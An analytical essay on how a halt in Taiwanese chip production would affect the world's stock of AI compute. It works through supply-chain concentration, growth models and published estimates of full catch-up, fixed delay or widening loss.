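# Would AI compute catch up after a Taiwan chip supply shock?

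## How AI chips are made and how a Taiwan shock would cut supply

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the huge amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. American companies design most AI chips, but one company in Taiwan, TSMC (the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), manufactures almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. If war, blockade or disaster stopped TSMC's work, existing data centres would keep running, but most of the new chips added to them each year would not arrive. Whether AI computing power could later catch up depends in part on which steps of chipmaking stop.

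### From design to data centre

*How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Other firms then assemble the packaged chips into servers. Design happens mostly in the United States, at Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and their engineering partners. Engineers design each chip for one particular manufacturing process, and getting it to work on a different one takes years, as Stratechery's January 2026 essay *TSMC Risk* points out. In an emergency, Nvidia therefore could not give Samsung a finished design and expect chips a few months later.

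Fabrication takes place in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Chipmakers label each generation of the technology, or process node, in nanometres, and call the newest nodes leading-edge. Current AI chips use the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes (TSMC's 4 nm node belongs to the 5 nm family). A wafer typically spends three months or more in the fab. Technicians then test it, cut it into dies (several dozen per wafer for an AI processor), and discard the faulty ones. Epoch AI puts the yield, or share of dies that work, at 50–85% for leading-edge dies, with larger dies at the lower end.

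The processor also needs very fast memory right beside it. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, found that three firms make essentially all of it. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so South Korean firms mostly control this step.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one AI chip. Nearly every high-end AI chip goes through TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). When a package fails, the die and memory already attached to it are scrapped too. Epoch AI assumes that the wafer leaves the fab about 10 weeks before the finished chip is sold. Testing and cutting take one to four of those weeks, and packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight. Another Epoch AI estimate puts fabrication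 16 weeks before shipment. Including the months in the fab, turning a blank wafer into a saleable chip takes roughly half a year.

Contract manufacturers then build the chips into servers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. Installing the servers adds a further delay. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which draws on customs records, places 72% of all AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

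An AI chip needs a processor die, HBM and a packaging slot, so the scarcest of these limits total output. Packaging was the tighter constraint in the winter of 2024–25, when the four largest American designers took 98–99% of all CoWoS capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines quickly, and by the second half of 2025 HBM was scarcer.

### Taiwan's share, and what other places make

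Epoch AI uses a range of 85–95% for TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nm and below, with a central figure of 90%. Taiwan's share is a little lower because TSMC also runs a fab in Arizona. TSMC planned this first Arizona fab for about 20,000 wafers a month, which is about 6% of the roughly 325,000 a month that Epoch AI's estimates imply TSMC finished at 3 nm and 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025. Taiwan therefore makes very roughly 80–90% of the world's leading-edge wafers.

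One firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging for current AI chips, according to Akimitsu. He measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. HBM scores 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100. The machines that print leading-edge circuits score 10,000 because the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier. Chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as Stratechery notes. If Taiwan's packaging plants stopped, Arizona could go on making wafers but would have almost nowhere to send them. Packaging capacity is also growing fast. Analysts' benchmarks collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at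 the end of 2026.

The remaining 5–15% of leading-edge wafer capacity belongs mostly to Samsung and Intel. In addition to HBM, Samsung makes leading-edge processors in South Korea. Intel's newest process, 18A, is in volume production, mainly for Intel's own processors. According to Stratechery, Intel is technically close to TSMC but not equal to it, and the main obstacle for both Intel and Samsung is the lack of large outside customers. Neither is a significant source of AI accelerators today.

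SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes mostly older kinds of chip, at 28 nm and above. A small part of its output, including processors for Huawei's Ascend line of AI chips, is at around 7 nm. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines out of China, which makes it hard for SMIC to get much below that. Epoch AI's 10% figure for China includes the chips that China makes itself, so unless Huawei has exported a great many, SMIC has supplied less than a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024 Huawei shipped Ascend chips with the computing power of about 45,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip at the time, while Nvidia shipped about 550,000 H100s and H200s. The gap does not seem to have closed since. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest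 American one.

### Compute stock and compute flow

The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in use. The compute flow is the computing power of the new AI chips added in a year. An outage is a period in which Taiwanese chip supply stops or falls sharply. It removes most of the flow but none of the existing stock.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures both in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7, each about 2.3 times as fast on paper, count as about 2.3 million H100s. This rough measure includes chips that customers have received but not yet switched on, does not subtract retired chips, and leaves out chips from smaller designers. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

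In January 2026 the stock of AI chips stood at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It had tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that buyers installed 2.7 times as much compute that year as in 2024. Because about two-thirds of the stock was added in a single year, a halt in supply would quickly leave buyers with far less compute than they had planned on. A one-year halt in car imports would have a much smaller effect, since most of the cars a country planned to have would already be there.

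In the latest estimate, from the end of October 2026, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between Nvidia's chip generations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a figure in November 2026 of 2.6-fold growth in a year for computing capacity as a whole. This appears to refer to the total stock of capacity. If so, the stock's growth has slowed from the 3.3-fold a year that Epoch AI reported in January for the period since 2022. Some decline was bound to happen because the stock is the sum of past additions. Once those additions grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate drifts towards the same rate.

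### The blocked, damaged and destroyed cases

In the blocked case, the fabs are intact, but ships and aircraft cannot reach them. Chip design continues in the United States and HBM production continues in South Korea, but the memory cannot reach a packaging line. Inside Taiwan, wafer-making and packaging can continue only while fuel, gases, chemicals and spare parts last, and the finished chips cannot leave. Buyers abroad would have to rely on existing inventory. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory at cost, according to Epoch AI, including $8.8 billion of finished products and $8.8 billion of part-made products. Much of the part-made stock was probably being packaged or tested in Taiwan, so buyers abroad could not have obtained it during a blockade. The finished stock included about 700,000 older H200s that Nvidia probably intended for China, so some of it would not have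 helped most buyers.

In the damaged case, an earthquake or a limited attack has put fabs or packaging plants out of action, but the staff are still in place and the ports may still be open. Damage to the packaging plants alone would halt nearly all AI chip production even if every fab kept running, and unpackaged wafers would pile up. AI chip supply would suffer less if only some of the fabs were damaged, because AI chips take only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers and TSMC could favour them over phone processors.

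In the destroyed case, the fabs are gone and their staff have dispersed. Wafer production, packaging and any server assembly in Taiwan all stop. The loss would probably affect fabs in other countries too, because Samsung and Intel also use inputs from Taiwanese firms, many of them close to TSMC's plants around Hsinchu.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A milder disruption similar to the blocked case occurred in March 2026, when the war between Iran and the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz to most commercial shipping. Taiwan's ports stayed open, but a large part of its fuel could no longer leave the Persian Gulf.

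Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) produced 48% of its electricity in 2025, up from 21% in 2019, and a third of that gas came from Qatar (Miller, *Usines de puces électroniques*). TSMC alone uses about a tenth of the island's power. Gas is hard to store in large amounts, and Taiwan had only about 11 days' supply in reserve, compared with at least 52 days in South Korea (Bloomberg, republished by Perfil as *Guerra en Irán pone en duda el suministro global de semiconductores*). South Korea's chipmakers also depend on imported fuel (Semafor, *Iran war threatens global chip supply*, 2026), so the closure put memory chip production at some risk too.

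The second worry was helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and tools. Qatar processes about a third of the world's supply. Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* described helium as the lesser problem, since the United States and Australia could also supply it. Miller thought a shortage was likely if Qatari exports stayed suspended beyond April, because a fab needs months to qualify gas from a new supplier. Import figures published later support Miller's concern. Taiwan took nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

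The government found other gas, and by mid-March it said it had secured LNG supplies until mid-May. It had also contracted for more American gas from June, and it could burn more coal. In late June the state energy company CPC still expected no Qatari cargoes before September, as Liu reported in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (2026). But all of these substitutes came by sea or from stockpiles that ships had filled. A blockade of Taiwan itself would stop the American and Australian cargoes as well as the Qatari ones.

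There is no sign that AI chip output fell. In *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (1 July 2026), Chiang reported that higher input costs were spreading but saw no direct shortage of semiconductors. This fits Akimitsu's argument that an upstream input makes up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price for it hardly matters, whereas losing the input entirely stops production. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that their combined computing power doubled. If chips ship 10 weeks after their wafers are finished, TSMC would have finished the wafers for those third-quarter chips between late April and late July, mostly while traffic through the strait was still disrupted.

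TPUs are one product line, and their sales might have grown faster without the war. A mild shortage would also affect AI chips last. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, quoted by Tom's Hardware in March, expected chipmakers short of helium to prioritize high-margin AI chips over less profitable parts. Steady AI chip output therefore does not rule out losses elsewhere in the industry.

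## What catching up would mean in numbers

There seems to be no published model of how AI compute would recover from a Taiwan shock. The closest is a short simulation in a forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The simulation cuts an American AI company's compute production in the month of the invasion, then has it grow at its old monthly rate. Production never returns to its earlier path under that rule, so the failure to catch up is built into the simulation. A few lines of algebra can set out the alternatives.

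### Three paths after a two-year outage

Let $P_0$ be the compute flow when the outage begins and $g$ its growth rate. Without a shock, the flow $t$ years later would be

$$P(t) = P_0 e^{gt}.$$

If nobody retires chips, the stock is the sum of all past flow, which equals $P(t)/g$ and grows at the same rate as the flow. The pre-shock trend is the path this stock would have followed had its earlier growth continued. During an outage of $D$ years, the flow is zero, so the stock stays constant while the trend keeps growing.

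Suppose the flow triples every year, somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI currently measures, and the outage lasts two years. The trend stock grows ninefold in that time, so when supply resumes the actual stock is one ninth of trend, or 11%. Any catching up after that depends on the flow.

In a full catch-up, the flow of new chips returns to the level of its pre-shock trend, and the stock then converges on its own trend. If the flow returns at once, the first year's new chips alone equal two-thirds of the trend stock. The stock reaches 70% of trend after one year, 90% after two and 97% after three. It is two years behind trend at restoration, about four months behind a year later and about five weeks behind a year after that.

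In a fixed delay, the flow restarts at $P_0$, where it stopped, and grows at the old rate. The stock then stays permanently at one ninth of trend, which means it still reaches every level of compute, but two years later than it would have.

In a widening loss, growth resumes at a lower rate than before the shock. If the flow restarts at $P_0$ and only doubles each year, after three years the stock is 5% of trend and the delay has grown from two years to about 2.7. The delay then keeps growing by more than four months a year. The term "permanent loss" covers both a fixed delay and a widening loss. Economists would describe a series that fully recovers as trend-reverting, whereas each shock to a random walk has a permanent effect.

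| Years after restoration | Full catch-up | Fixed delay | Widening loss (flow doubles yearly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 70% | 11% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 97% | 11% | 5% |

*Compute stock as a share of the pre-shock trend after a two-year outage, if the trend triples every year.*

### Lost chips and lost growth

The chips not made during the outage add up to $P_0(e^{gD}-1)/g$, or about 7.3 times the yearly flow when the outage began. An industry back on trend would be producing nine times that flow, so the backlog would equal only about 0.8 years of its output. A longer outage would hardly raise this figure. With the flow tripling every year, the missing chips can never exceed 0.91 years of trend output, because most of them would have been made in the last year or so of the outage.

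An industry that restarts at its old level would need more than seven years to clear the same backlog. So whether capacity kept growing while supply was down, in Taiwan or elsewhere, matters much more than whether fabs can run overtime to make up lost output.

Two years without growth in chip production would eventually leave the stock of AI chips as far below trend as two years without any new chips. If Taiwan kept shipping AI chips at the old rate for two years but nobody could add capacity, the stock would be at 36% of trend when the freeze ended. If production then resumed tripling each year from the old level, the stock would fall to 19% of trend a year later and 14% a year after that, eventually approaching 11%. The chips made during the freeze would be useful while they were new, but later production would soon far exceed them.

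Returning to trend from the old level takes faster growth than before the shock, because the trend keeps rising. To regain the trend flow within $n$ years, the flow has to grow by a factor of $3^{(n+2)/n}$ a year. That annual factor is about 6.2 for a three-year recovery, 4.7 for five years and 3.7 for ten. The flow did grow about sixfold in 2023, but it started from a much smaller base, Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants were already running, and growth at a comparable rate has never lasted three years.

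### Where the growth comes from

Compute flow is the number of leading-edge wafers made, times the share that go into AI chips, times the computing power of the finished chips from each AI wafer. A shock would affect each of these factors differently, so it helps to know how much each has contributed.

The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data imply that world production of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose from about 2.50 million in 2024 to 3.83 million in 2025, a factor of 1.5. The share going to the four largest American AI chip designers rose from about 7.1% to about 10%, a factor of 1.4. AI wafers therefore rose from roughly 177,000 to 383,000. Since new compute grew by a factor of 2.7 in the same year, computing power per wafer must have grown by a factor of about 1.25.

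On these figures, more wafers account for a little over two-fifths of the year's growth in logarithmic terms, a larger AI share for about a third, and more computing power per wafer for the rest. The last figure is the least certain because it is a remainder, so it includes any errors in the others. An alternative estimate by Epoch AI puts the AI designers' share of advanced dies in 2025 at about 12%, which would leave almost no growth to attribute to computing power per wafer. On the other hand, the wafer count includes chips that Nvidia made but could not sell because of export controls, so the calculation understates the computing power per wafer of the chips it did sell.

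*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, had earlier split growth in compute flow into only two factors. Dean expected chip efficiency to grow 1.35 times a year and the quantity of AI chips produced to grow 1.65 times, which together make about 2.2 times. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit output before the end of 2027, since AI would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity. After that, he expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year and growth in compute flow to about 1.7 times.

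AI seems to be reaching that limit early, at least at 3 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. This estimate covers one node and includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, so it does not contradict the figure of a tenth of all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. But all the main AI chip families are moving to 3 nm, so that is the node that matters for them.

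As AI's share of wafers approaches 100%, reallocation can add less. Going from 60% to 86% multiplies AI's wafers by 1.4, while going from 86% to 100% would multiply them by less than 1.2. This limits recovery because reallocation is the quickest of the three factors to change. Given enough memory and packaging, a restarted TSMC could multiply AI chip output several times over if AI had a tenth of its wafers, but would have little left to reallocate if AI already had 86%. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 wafers that smartphones use at 3 nm in 2026 would yield about 0.7 million extra Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's newest generation. That one-off gain would be useful, but TSMC's customers are already bidding for it without any shock.

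Making more wafers requires more fab space, which TSMC was already short of before any shock. Chiam and colleagues expect a shortage of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, to keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years. Computing power per wafer is the one factor that could improve during an outage, because designers outside Taiwan could keep working. If a better chip were ready when the fabs reopened, the flow would restart somewhat above $P_0$ even with the same number of wafers.

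### Changing the assumptions

A complete halt is the extreme case. If a tenth of the pre-shock flow survived, the compute stock would be 14% of trend when supply was restored, instead of 11%. If half survived but did not grow, it would be 23%. If plants outside Taiwan supplied half of the *trend* flow throughout, which would mean tripling their output each year, the stock would be at 56% of trend when supply was restored and, in a full catch-up, at 85% a year later. In these cases too, continued growth in the remaining supply matters more than how much of it survives the shock.

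Slower trend growth makes the initial gap shallower, but also slower to close:

| Yearly growth of flow on trend | Stock at restoration | One year later | Three years later | Growth needed to regain trend flow in three years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11% | 70% | 97% | 6.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 2.5 times | 16% | 66% | 95% | 4.6 times | 3.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 35% | 62% | 87% | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |

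*Stock as a share of trend after a two-year outage. The columns for one and three years later assume that the flow returns to trend at once; the last two columns assume that it restarts at its old level.*

If the stock of AI compute grows 1.7-fold a year, a fixed two-year delay would leave it at 35% of trend for good. The same delay would produce a different percentage gap at another growth rate, so a gap measured in years is usually the better guide.

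Chips also wear out or become too costly to run. This normally has little effect on the total because most of the stock is new, but during an outage no new chips arrive to outnumber the old ones. If, for illustration, a fifth of the stock failed each year, the stock after two years would be 7% of trend instead of 11%. The gap would then close faster, because some of the missing chips would have been scrapped by then even without the outage. A full catch-up would bring the stock to 75% of trend after one year, compared with 70% without wear. If the flow restarted from its old level, the delay would begin at about 2.4 years and gradually return to two. Owners who could not replace their chips would presumably keep them running for longer.

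The hardest assumption to defend is that the trend would have continued. AI spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year while AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates would increase compute flow roughly 2.2-fold a year, but few budgets can grow that fast for long. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving by 30% a year, compute flow would grow only 1.3-fold a year, and a two-year delay would leave the stock about 40% short instead of 89%.

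A slowdown in growth can also help the industry catch up, depending on its cause. Suppose that, without a shock, the flow would have tripled each year for two more years and then grown 1.7 times a year because of a shortage of cleanrooms or money. An industry that restarts at the old level after two years can triple its output each year until it meets the same limit two years later. It is still two years late, but its flow has risen from 11% to 35% of what it would have been, because it tripled each year while the no-shock flow grew more slowly. If growth instead slows on a particular date, for example because investors tire of AI in 2029, the restarted industry slows too, and its flow stays at 11% of the no-shock level. In both cases, comparing the actual flow with a forecast that extends the old growth rate would wrongly show a widening loss.

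### From a compute gap to later AI capabilities

A two-year delay in compute might not delay AI capabilities by two years, because better algorithms also improve AI. The effect depends largely on whether software progress needs compute too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that it does. The paper models a gradual slowdown in compute growth, not an outage.

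They measure capability by the time horizon used by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long the system can work on its own.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by an algorithmic factor $A$, so an algorithm twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the compute. Algorithms in turn improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute $E$:

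$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and $\lambda$ sets how much additional experiments help. When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. If training and experimental compute keep constant shares of the total, and $F$ is a power law, this gives

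$$\text{growth rate of } Y = c \times \text{growth rate of } (E + C),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This relationship rests on the fact that both quantities grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months.

To estimate $c$, Whitfill and colleagues used only OpenAI, the company with the most data. They reconstructed its research compute from 2018 to 2025 from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, and took its models' time horizons from METR. For later years they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more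 of the progress toward them falls in the years of slow growth.

Two trends that both rise steadily are weak evidence that one causes the other, so the paper also tested the power law separately. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes built with much the same algorithms. If the theory holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The test covered only two families, and the trend showed signs of levelling off at the top of the range. Allowing for the levelling off lengthens the projected delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

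More recent evidence casts doubt on the assumption of steady growth. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. Unless OpenAI's compute also began to grow twice as fast, something other than compute contributed, or the old constant no longer holds.

The most important assumption for a Taiwan shock is that experiments, not researchers, limit software progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That result depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute, which is disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports two conflicting estimates. In its baseline model, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so researchers could keep improving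 software while chips were scarce. In the alternative model, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more and more compute, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

A compute shortage would also limit research done by AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the effective number of AI researchers as the compute available to run them multiplied by an adjustment for their quality, so with a fixed stock of chips their number can grow only by taking compute from other uses. Whitfill and colleagues treat better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, which the same paper points out is valid only if algorithmic gains are equally large at every scale. If some gains appear only in very large training runs, a compute shortage would slow software progress more than their model implies.

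An outage would also interrupt the steady growth in compute that their simple proportionality assumes. Taken literally, the proportionality implies that the time horizon would stop improving as soon as compute stopped growing. Their underlying equation for $A$ implies a smaller slowdown, because laboratories with a fixed amount of compute can still run experiments. If $\lambda$ is 1 and experimental compute had been tripling every year, two years with no growth would still bring a little over half of the usual software progress in logarithmic terms. The benefit of this progress would fade once compute began growing again, because later, much larger experiments would outweigh those run during the outage. If compute were delayed by a fixed two years, capabilities would therefore be less than two years behind at first, and their delay would later approach two years.

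The leading laboratories could also outbid everyone else for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If the world's stock stopped growing when the two companies had 20% of it, they could keep up that pace for at most 14 months before they were using every AI chip in the world. They would reach their limit sooner than that, because Google, Meta and the Chinese companies would not give up their chips. Still, a short outage might barely slow progress on the most advanced models, and smaller developers and ordinary users might bear most of the shortage. The larger the leaders' share before the shock, the less they could grow by taking over existing chips.

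## Three views: full catch-up, fixed delay and widening loss

Published estimates of how far a Taiwan war would set back chipmaking or AI range from 20 months to 15 years or more, partly because they measure different things. The 20-month estimate is for how long other companies would need to catch up with TSMC. A middle estimate of "a few years" is for the delay to very advanced AI, and the 15-year estimate is for the setback to world output of all chips. None is an estimate of AI compute, and they come from short passages in longer works, a podcast page and online comments. But the reasoning behind them suggests the three paths for compute.

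### Full catch-up

The case for a full catch-up appears mostly in objections to gloomier forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued that a war over Taiwan could delay advanced AI by years. In the online discussion of their paper, one reader thought they had put too much weight on a single company. In another forum thread, a commenter rejected the idea that losing Taiwan's fabs would cost the world ten years or more. Put together and completed, the argument runs as follows:

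1. TSMC's rivals are close behind. The reader put Samsung about one process node behind and Intel about two. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, similarly put the United States one or two generations behind Taiwan, "if not more".
2. Cost holds the rivals back more than ability does. According to an essay at TechSpot, Intel has the know-how and equipment to make leading-edge chips but cannot yet make them at a profit.
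3. In a severe shortage, cost would matter much less. Buyers would pay far more for chips, and governments would step in. The forum commenter mentioned the Defense Production Act, which lets the American president direct private industry in an emergency, and even help from the military.
4. Chip designers would keep working during the outage, so each wafer would carry more computing power when production resumed.
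5. Customers who could not buy chips during the outage would still want them afterwards.

If the first three premises hold, the lost capacity would return, but this would not be a full catch-up because the trend would have kept rising in the meantime. The last two premises are meant to close the remaining gap, and they seem to have no prominent defender in print.

Some of the evidence for the first premise has improved since 2023. Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren't running the same race anymore* notes that all three companies entered 2 nm-class production within twelve months of one another, although Samsung is still working on its yields. The reader also pointed out that Nvidia was using Samsung for its newest GPUs only a year earlier. That was true of its gaming chips, but TSMC already made the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time.

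An outage would also stop TSMC's technology from advancing, so Samsung and Intel would only have to reach the point where it left off. Some commenters doubt that anyone can catch TSMC in normal times, because they expect it to have moved on to the next node by the time Samsung matches its 2024 technology. One of them, who thought catching up within ten years was infeasible, made an exception for a war that destroyed TSMC.

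*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the 20-month estimate to a report it does not name. The post does not explain whether 20 months is the time needed to match TSMC's technology or to replace its output. Its wording, that other firms would "catch up to TSMC", suggests technology. In that case, Samsung or Intel might be able to make equally good chips after 20 months, but perhaps only in small numbers.

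Even if the 20 months did refer to output, they would not necessarily mean a full catch-up. Suppose that nobody shipped AI chips for 20 months, and that rivals then matched TSMC's pre-shock output and grew at the pre-shock rate. This would be a fixed delay of 20 months, and at the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the compute stock would stay at about 22% of trend. To catch up fully, rivals would have to match what TSMC would have been making by then, about four and a half times its pre-shock output.

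### Fixed delay

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote their paper for a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had earlier advised chip companies. They estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, would exist by 2043. They calculated this by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions.

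One condition is that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, and they give a 70% chance that it will be met. Their main example of such a war is an invasion of Taiwan. They expect an invasion to stop most AI chip production even if it does not start a wider war, because other countries would respond with sanctions. The chips would therefore not reach their buyers even if the fabs were undamaged and the sea lanes open.

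The reader who thought them too pessimistic took them to be saying that transformative AGI was infeasible without TSMC. The reply denied this and explained why they nevertheless expected to lose a handful of years:

1. TSMC makes all the advanced AI chips, and its rivals already have customers. Nvidia would have to bid for capacity at Samsung, and Samsung would have to find out how far it could get out of its existing contracts.
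2. Engineers from both companies would have to adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's fabs, make new masks (the plates that carry a chip's pattern) and sort out early manufacturing and yield problems.
3. Samsung could not serve everyone. Apple and TSMC's other customers would want the same capacity, so the industry would need new fabs before Nvidia could get back to the volumes it had at TSMC.
4. Companies would hesitate to pay for those fabs while they could not tell whether the conflict was about to escalate or end.
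5. None of this would stop AI development for good, so transformative AGI would still arrive, a few years late.

This is a fixed delay because the third premise ends with Nvidia back at its *original* volume, not the volume it would have reached without the war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not say how fast output would grow after that point, so their argument depends on an undefended assumption that growth returns to its old rate. If "a few years" means three, and compute is delayed by as long as transformative AGI is, the compute stock would stay at about 6% of its trend level at the recent growth rate.

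The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* explicitly assumes in its simulation that compute production resumes its old growth after an invasion. It supposes that world compute production grows 2.25-fold a year and AI's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so production for AI grows about 3.4-fold a year. On those figures, a war that cut production to a tenth without stopping it would delay AI compute by about 1.9 years.

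The length of the delay also depends on how important AI is to chipmakers when the war starts. The reply to the reader gave two examples. In 2023, Nvidia would probably have lost a bidding war with Apple, which was making about $10 billion in profit a month and would have lost most of it without chips. In an imagined 2035, Nvidia is worth $10 trillion and can outbid anyone, but it already fills most of Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's, so it has nowhere left to move production. The situation in 2026 is between the two. AI takes more of TSMC's 3 nm output than phones do, while Samsung still makes few AI accelerators. Nvidia could win capacity from other buyers much more easily than in 2023, and Samsung's fabs would still have other customers to displace.

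The reader was also unsure how much of the risk in the paper came from losing TSMC and how much from a war that spread around the world. The reply did not separate the two, but it explained why a short delay could matter so much to the paper's forecast. If transformative AGI would otherwise have arrived in the last five or ten years before 2043, losing a few years might give it an even chance of missing the deadline. The reader accepted this explanation. The 30% risk from war therefore depends heavily on the choice of 2043 as the deadline, and it does not measure the share of computing power that a war would destroy.

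### Widening loss

In the written introduction to ChinaTalk's 2022 podcast *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, host Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad wrote that if war or embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world production "would fall to early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". They put the cost of replacing the industry in the trillions. The 15-year estimate is theirs, not that of the podcast's guests, chip policy specialists Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association and Hassan Khan.

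The introduction does not show how they arrived at 15 years, or say whether "early 2000s levels" means the number of chips or their quality. The conversation itself gives a fuller argument:

1. New fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take a few years to build, and Breckenfeld called even that optimistic.
2. A new fab might not achieve good yields. TSMC is unusually good at getting high yields from processes that almost everyone else finds difficult, though Breckenfeld gave Samsung credit for this too.
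3. If Taiwan's engineers were out of reach as well, other companies would have to relearn methods that TSMC keeps secret. Breckenfeld thought this would put the world "a decade behind, at least".
4. TSMC's own staff are only part of what would be lost. Engineers from ASML and from Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, work beside TSMC's fabs, and Schneider added that its suppliers were not building factories in Arizona.
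5. Factories are easier to replace than the people who run them. Breckenfeld called retraining an entire engineering workforce "a generational effort".
6. The economy that would have to pay for all this would be in trouble too. Breckenfeld expected cloud computing to stop growing, which sounded to him like a global recession, though he added that he was not an economist.

Khan explained why having a few experts abroad would not be enough. TSMC's leaders had said that their best engineers could go to any fab in Taiwan to solve a problem, but sending them to Arizona took two days and left them jet-lagged. He was a little more hopeful than Breckenfeld about what could be saved, because some employees of TSMC's suppliers were not from Taiwan and would probably take their skills to fabs in other countries. Those countries would benefit after a delay, but the world as a whole would still lose.

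Being a decade behind is a very long fixed delay. The loss widens only if the industry also grows more slowly than before. Neither guest says this outright, but growth would slow if the missing engineers were the people who would have developed the next nodes and raised their yields. The written introduction goes further with a scenario in which world output stays at an early-2000s level for 15 years. Each of those years would add another year to the delay in chip production.

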